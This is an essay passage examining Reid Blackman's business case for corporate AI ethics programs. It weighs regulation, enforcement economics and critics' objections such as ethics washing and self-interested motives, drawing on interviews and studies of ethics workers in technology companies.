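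Many companies aren't in any such race and still do nothing. Asked why, Blackman told Pondering AI, "They don't feel the pain yet." He told BRINK that their usual strategy is "one of crossed fingers". Some think they don't use AI, although their personnel or marketing departments are buying software that contains it. He calls such purchases Trojan horses and says even these companies should at least check what they buy. In 2023 he estimated that more than half of companies had no AI ethics program, although the number with one had risen sharply over five years. He didn't expect most to adopt one without "highly enforced, strict regulations".

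Blackman wants those regulations to focus on preventing nightmares. He thinks government exists, at a minimum, to protect people's access to what they need for a decent life, so it should prohibit uses of AI that threaten that access and let companies decide the rest. He says the rules should suit both Hobby Lobby, a craft chain with conservative Christian owners, and Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company known for environmental campaigning.

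Enforcement matters more than how strictly a law is worded. A company could rationally skip the $200,000 yearly audit when exposure was unlikely. But suppose a regulator inspects one hiring tool in ten each year and fines a company $2 million if its tool is biased. The expected fine for a biased tool is 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000, so the audit pays for itself even if no journalist ever investigates. If the regulator inspects one tool in a hundred, the expected fine under the same law drops to $20,000. In the EU, according to Data Protection Report, enforcement can begin in practice only once each member state has set up its authority.

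Even large fines may not deter the richest companies. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices. For Facebook in 2019, that would have been about $5 billion, roughly the amount the Federal Trade Commission fined it that year.

### Between no law and strict law

The business case has to rest on lawsuits and reputation where no law exists or is likely, and it is hardly needed where a strict, well-enforced law already compels companies to act. When Blackman predicts that most companies wouldn't act without strict rules, he more or less concedes that his argument hasn't persuaded them. Some of them have misjudged their risks, for example by overlooking the software they buy, and a better explanation might help. But a company that releases a product early to beat a rival may have judged its interests correctly, and only a rule would change its behavior.

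Blackman can, without contradicting himself, advise executives on what to do now and tell governments what executives won't do. But the regulatory part of his case depends on governments listening to him. The law professor Aram Gavoor notes in City Journal that some companies adopt voluntary programs partly to keep government from intervening.

His best reply is that most companies are somewhere in between, facing rules that are vague, slow or unfinished. Europe's new ban on sexual deepfakes is an example. It covers image generators that aren't meant for such material if they foreseeably produce it and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Companies had just over four months between the ban's publication and its start. A company that had already identified this nightmare, tried to make its own system produce such images and built filters in response would have had little left to do.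 It would also have had records to show a regulator who asked whether its safeguards were reasonable.

Early work is less useful when a rule prescribes a particular test, as New York City's does. A company can examine its hiring tool carefully and still not have the audit the city requires. Early work can also go out of date, and Blackman repeated this complaint about company-wide policies on Unscripted with Jeff Pedowitz (*Unscripted with Reid Blackman*, 2026). If he is right, a company that followed his 2022 advice and now uses AI agents will have to rebuild its program before Europe's high-risk rules start.

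## The objection that this reduces ethics to self-interest

Some critics would object to Blackman's argument even if every AI ethics program paid for itself, because a company that followed it would treat people decently only out of self-interest. They also expect such a company to overlook some harms, fail to ask whether a product should exist, and use ethics as publicity.

Three critics address Blackman by name. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, commented on the 2020 article. The technology consultant Emily Gorcenski reviewed *Ethical Machines* in *Book Report* (2023), and Andrei Rogobete reviewed it for CEME, the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics. The academic critics write about corporate technology ethics in general, so their complaints apply to Blackman only as far as his advice resembles what they describe.

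### The wrong motive

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant argues that his honesty has no moral worth if he is honest only because it is good for trade. The same reasoning applies to a bank that checks its lending model for bias only because it fears a scandal.

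This criticism applies more to the bank than to the check. Applicants get the same fair decision whatever the bank's reasons, and Kant agrees that the shopkeeper serves his customers honestly. The motive starts to matter to applicants and customers when honesty stops being profitable. A shopkeeper who cared only about trade would have no reason to charge a fair price to a tourist who will never come back.

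Blackman replies that hardly anyone has a single motive. He told Pondering AI that some companies really care, while others fear for their brand or want to be known as leaders in ethics, and that the mix of motives also varies from person to person within a company. When some of his clients' programs stalled, a colleague concluded that "they don't care about ethics". Blackman disagreed. He told People Managing People that his clients are mostly "good people who wanna do the right thing, period". Companies that hire an ethics consultant aren't a typical sample, however. He first blamed the delays on technology executives who had never learned how to change an organization, but then decided that the standard approach required too much agreement among senior executives.

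If he is right about people, the business case has a fairly modest purpose. A personnel manager who worries about rejected applicants may not get money for an audit by raising that worry, but she might get it by mentioning the risk of a lawsuit. That risk gives the company a second reason for the audit without replacing the first. Blackman himself separates the two kinds of reason. After saying that most companies' brands couldn't survive breaking things, he added that ethically they shouldn't break things anyway.

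### Harms that cost the company nothing

If a company justifies its ethics program by the money it saves, the program covers only harms that are expensive to the company. It leaves out harms that nobody discovers, that earn more than they cost, or whose victims can't sue, complain effectively or go elsewhere. For instance, if the chance of exposure was below 2%, auditing the hiring tool would cost more than it was expected to save, however many women the tool rejected.

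Blackman answers that avoiding harm comes first in ethics as well as in business. He told Pondering AI that he holds this "just straight up as an ethicist". He also told Lemonade that companies should focus on avoiding "ethical, reputational, and legal risks". Listing ethical risk separately would be redundant if it were only another name for the other two.

When Lemonade asked Blackman how he convinces companies, he named three things that businesses dislike: a tarnished reputation, an investigation or lawsuit, and the loss of customers' trust. All three are harms to the company. He counts ethical risk among the things to avoid, but doesn't give it as a reason to avoid them. Similarly, when he described to People Managing People how easily executives can name an ethical nightmare, the consequence he gave was angry investors.

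The separate item matters little unless it can sometimes outweigh profit, and Blackman is unclear about whether it can. He told Compliance Week that companies can't eliminate ethical risk and have to mitigate it relative to "straightforward, bottom-line, profit risks". "I'm not trying to get them to radically rethink their priorities around ethics," he said.

Blackman could mean, harmlessly, that companies have to accept some risk of wronging people. No lender can promise that its model will never wrong anybody, and one that insisted on zero risk would have to stop lending, which would hurt applicants too. But he could also mean that it is acceptable for a company to wrong people if it earns enough by doing so, and he gives no rule for how much is enough.

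Blackman has a general argument for weighing values against each other. He said on Pondering AI that anyone who would sacrifice everything else for privacy is a fanatic. If peeking through someone's window would stop a genocide, he said, you should peek, and then you'd owe the person an apology. The example works because saving lives is a very strong moral reason. Raising quarterly profits is not as strong a reason, even counting the jobs and pensions that depend on them, so the example doesn't show that a company may deny applicants interviews to increase revenue.

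Ethical risk has the most force in Blackman's approach where he stops weighing it against profit. A guardrail such as "We will never sell customer data" commits a company to turning down a profitable offer, and it would be worthless if the finance department could reopen it whenever the price was high enough. A company could protect job applicants in the same way by refusing to release any hiring tool that fails a bias test, whatever the tool might earn. But where the bias is unlikely to be exposed, the reason for making that promise has to be an ethical one. A business case can show that an audit is worth buying, but not that the company owed one to the women its tool rejected.

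Gorcenski complains that Blackman seems unwilling to say that ethics might mean "leaving millions or billions of dollars on the table". This fairly describes how Blackman talks to executives, though following a guardrail could cost a company that much.

The nightmare method can also miss harm to people without influence, because the company decides who lists the nightmares. The team Blackman describes for a hiring tool includes no job applicants, and insiders may not worry about the same things as outsiders. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In one of them, by Jakesch and others, the American public gave transparency, accountability and privacy a higher priority than AI practitioners did.

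The review also found that companies usually consult users only after settling a product's main features. The user of a hiring tool is the employer, not the rejected applicant. Blackman could add applicants to his teams without changing his method, but the business case gives a company little reason to invite them unless they can cause the company trouble.

### Asking how instead of whether

In the 2020 Harvard Business Review article, Blackman explains why academic ethicists are a poor fit for companies. The ethicists ask "Should we do this?" and whether it would be good for society, while businesses tend to start from "Given that we are going to do this" and ask how to avoid making themselves vulnerable to ethical risks. Blackman built his approach to answer the businesses' question.

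Asking how to use a system safely can lead to a different result from asking whether to use it. One example is software that supposedly judges job applicants' honesty from their faces on video. A team asking the first question might test it on people with different skin colors, tell applicants about it and let them appeal. A team asking the second might decide that no employer should be scoring people's faces. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed ethics staff at technology companies, and several brought up a case in which the right solution was not to use AI. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) makes a political version of the objection, arguing that a focus on technical dilemmas such as algorithmic bias draws attention away from questions about power and profit.

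Blackman's examples suggest that a company can't indefinitely put off asking whether to pursue a project at all. According to his article, Amazon's engineers spent years on hiring software and then scrapped it because they couldn't stop it from discriminating against women. Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company, abandoned its plan for a "smart city" in Toronto after two years and $50 million. Blackman attributes this to a backlash over its unclear standards for handling data, although the company blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Both companies might have saved money by asking earlier whether to go ahead, so self-interest sometimes favors asking. It doesn't favor asking about a product that nobody should have built if that product sells well, breaks no law and works as intended.

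Downes's broader complaint was that a company could follow every step in the article and end up with a risk-management framework that has nothing to do with ethics. Perhaps businesses want exactly that, he added, "but then they shouldn't call it 'ethics'."

*Ethical Machines* partly answers him. It argues that a company can't get its "Structure" (its policies, processes and roles) right unless it understands the "Content", the ethical risks it wants to avoid. But the company still chooses which risks to avoid.

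### The low bar

Even a company that avoids every nightmare might do little good. Gorcenski wants AI ethics to serve a positive vision of human advancement, and compares it with medical research, where the accepted principles are respect for persons, justice and beneficence, which includes doing people good.

Blackman answers that nightmares are only where a program starts. In 2023 he described to Pondering AI a program that deals with nightmares in its first phase and with outcomes that are merely "pretty bad" in its second. From the beginning, staff learn to flag gray areas. But a company can easily postpone the later phases, especially if it adopted the program to avoid large losses and has now dealt with that risk.

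He also sets a low minimum standard so that companies with very different values can use the same method. He says Hobby Lobby, Patagonia and every company between them should be able to see why the method matters and adopt it in line with their existing values. He describes himself as an ethicist who helps people deliberate, not an activist or a priest who tells them what to conclude.

Hobby Lobby and Patagonia would presumably agree that a hiring tool mustn't reject women for being over forty. They might disagree about a chatbot that answers employees' questions about health insurance and leaves out certain contraceptives. Hobby Lobby won a Supreme Court case in 2014 over its owners' religious objection to covering some contraceptives, so it might not count the omission as a nightmare, while Patagonia might. Blackman thinks there is a fact about which of them is right, but his method lets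 each company act on its own view as long as that view is reasonable. This makes the method easier to adopt but less useful for finding out what a company owes its employees.

Rogobete suspects that some readers will doubt that looking for moral wrongs can clarify a company's position when its own staff disagree about what counts as wrong. Blackman's shift from ideals to nightmares partly answers this, because he expects less disagreement about nightmares.

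### Ethics for show

A company that wants an ethics program for its reputation may be able to get the reputation without the program. Critics call this ethics washing: talking about ethics to improve a company's image or put off regulation without changing its conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes such ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The company publishes its principles, but product plans and release dates drive its decisions.

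*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti 2022) criticizes ethics washing but also objects to "ethics bashing", or trivializing ethics and moral philosophy. Bietti argues that moral philosophy doesn't commit anyone to self-regulation and can help people compare ways of regulating technology. Blackman would agree, since he supports strict regulation, and it would be hard to accuse him of using ethics to delay it. But Bietti also opposes using the language of ethics merely as a means to other ends, and a company could easily use Blackman's program that way.

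In "Owning Ethics" (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied the people responsible for ethics inside technology companies. Ali and colleagues write that these "ethics owners" work against three common industry beliefs: that technology can fix most problems, that talent is rewarded, and that markets should decide. According to Deng and colleagues, the study also found that companies sometimes told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Avoiding nightmares could have much the same result if executives list only the public ones.

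Ali and colleagues studied the day-to-day experiences of such staff. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice, so the sample may not be typical.

The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly, but they lacked authority. Product managers controlled the time and money, and executives set launch dates, so an ethics recommendation that would delay a launch often had no effect. Companies rewarded people for improving figures such as revenue and monthly users. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Workers who pushed hard felt they were risking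 their careers, and those from marginalized backgrounds often felt this risk most. The researchers asked ten product managers at big technology firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company.

Some ethics workers were already using a version of Blackman's tactic. One said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. Instead, she told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product," which she found everyone could support.

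A stricter business case did worse. The intern with three bosses was on a team that had to show the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, so the company carried on as before. This is a serious problem for Blackman's approach, because if a company will prevent harm only to save money, the people who want to prevent it have to prove the savings, and they have hardly any reliable figures to use.

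More recent research has found something similar. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and in more than 120 of them, companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Arguments about long-term profit and reputation were one of practitioners' main ways of persuading executives, but practitioners in many studies said these arguments tended to produce surface-level compliance.

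The review also found progress. Fairness testing and documentation used to depend on individual volunteers, and more companies now treat them as routine work. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to see AI ethics as more important.

This evidence does not show that the business case causes ethics washing. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. Without the business case, a company that responds only to arguments about profit might have had no ethics program, and a weak program may be better than none.

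Procedure isn't a fault in itself, though many of these critics are suspicious of it. Ohio State University's *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?* draws on two years of interviews and surveys of AI ethics professionals, and concludes that the work is less about matching principles to actions than about setting up management structures and processes. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies where mandatory impact assessments sent sensitive products to a committee for approval, and they usually liked this. A committee that can refuse approval constrains a company, whatever the company's reasons for creating it.

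### Justified buy-in

Blackman's practical argument against ethics for show is that employees see through it. If data scientists think a program exists for publicity, he told Pondering AI, they will do the bare minimum and skip steps when nobody will hold them to account. He therefore wants justified buy-in, meaning that staff support the program because they understand the reasons for it, not because they fear being caught. He thinks companies can get it because many people care about not harming others.

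The business case can't win engineers' support by itself. If executives approved an ethics program only to avoid bad press, engineers are right to see it as publicity. To win them over, the company has to be able to say truthfully that it also cares about the people its products affect, and it has to act accordingly when a deadline is close.

Willing engineers aren't enough either. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had willing colleagues who liked them but still overruled them to meet launch dates. Blackman's newer method lets small teams start without the leadership from the top that he called essential in *Ethical Machines*, but these teams may also be overruled unless someone gives them the power to delay a release.

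### Blackman's commercial interest

Blackman sells the kind of program that his argument recommends. Gorcenski, who says she is also a consultant with high-paying clients, thinks this is why his book avoids asking what should happen to companies that ignore ethics. She says she is not accusing him of ethics washing. In 2023, Blackman called for strict, well-enforced regulation, which answers part of her complaint.

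When Blackman recommended on Pondering AI that companies put an ethicist on their risk committees, he said he hated to do so because "it sounds self-serving", but added that there are far more companies than he could ever help. His long refusal to claim that ethics makes companies faster also counts in his favor, though a skeptic might reply that he began making that claim at about the time he had a new method for managing AI agents.

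Blackman's financial interest is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it. A surgeon who earns money from operations has an incentive to recommend one, so a sensible patient gets a second opinion, but the patient may still need the operation. Blackman's income has no bearing on what Facebook paid after Cambridge Analytica, which anyone can look up. It matters more where he is the main source, as he is on how much his clients care about ethics and how well his pilots work.
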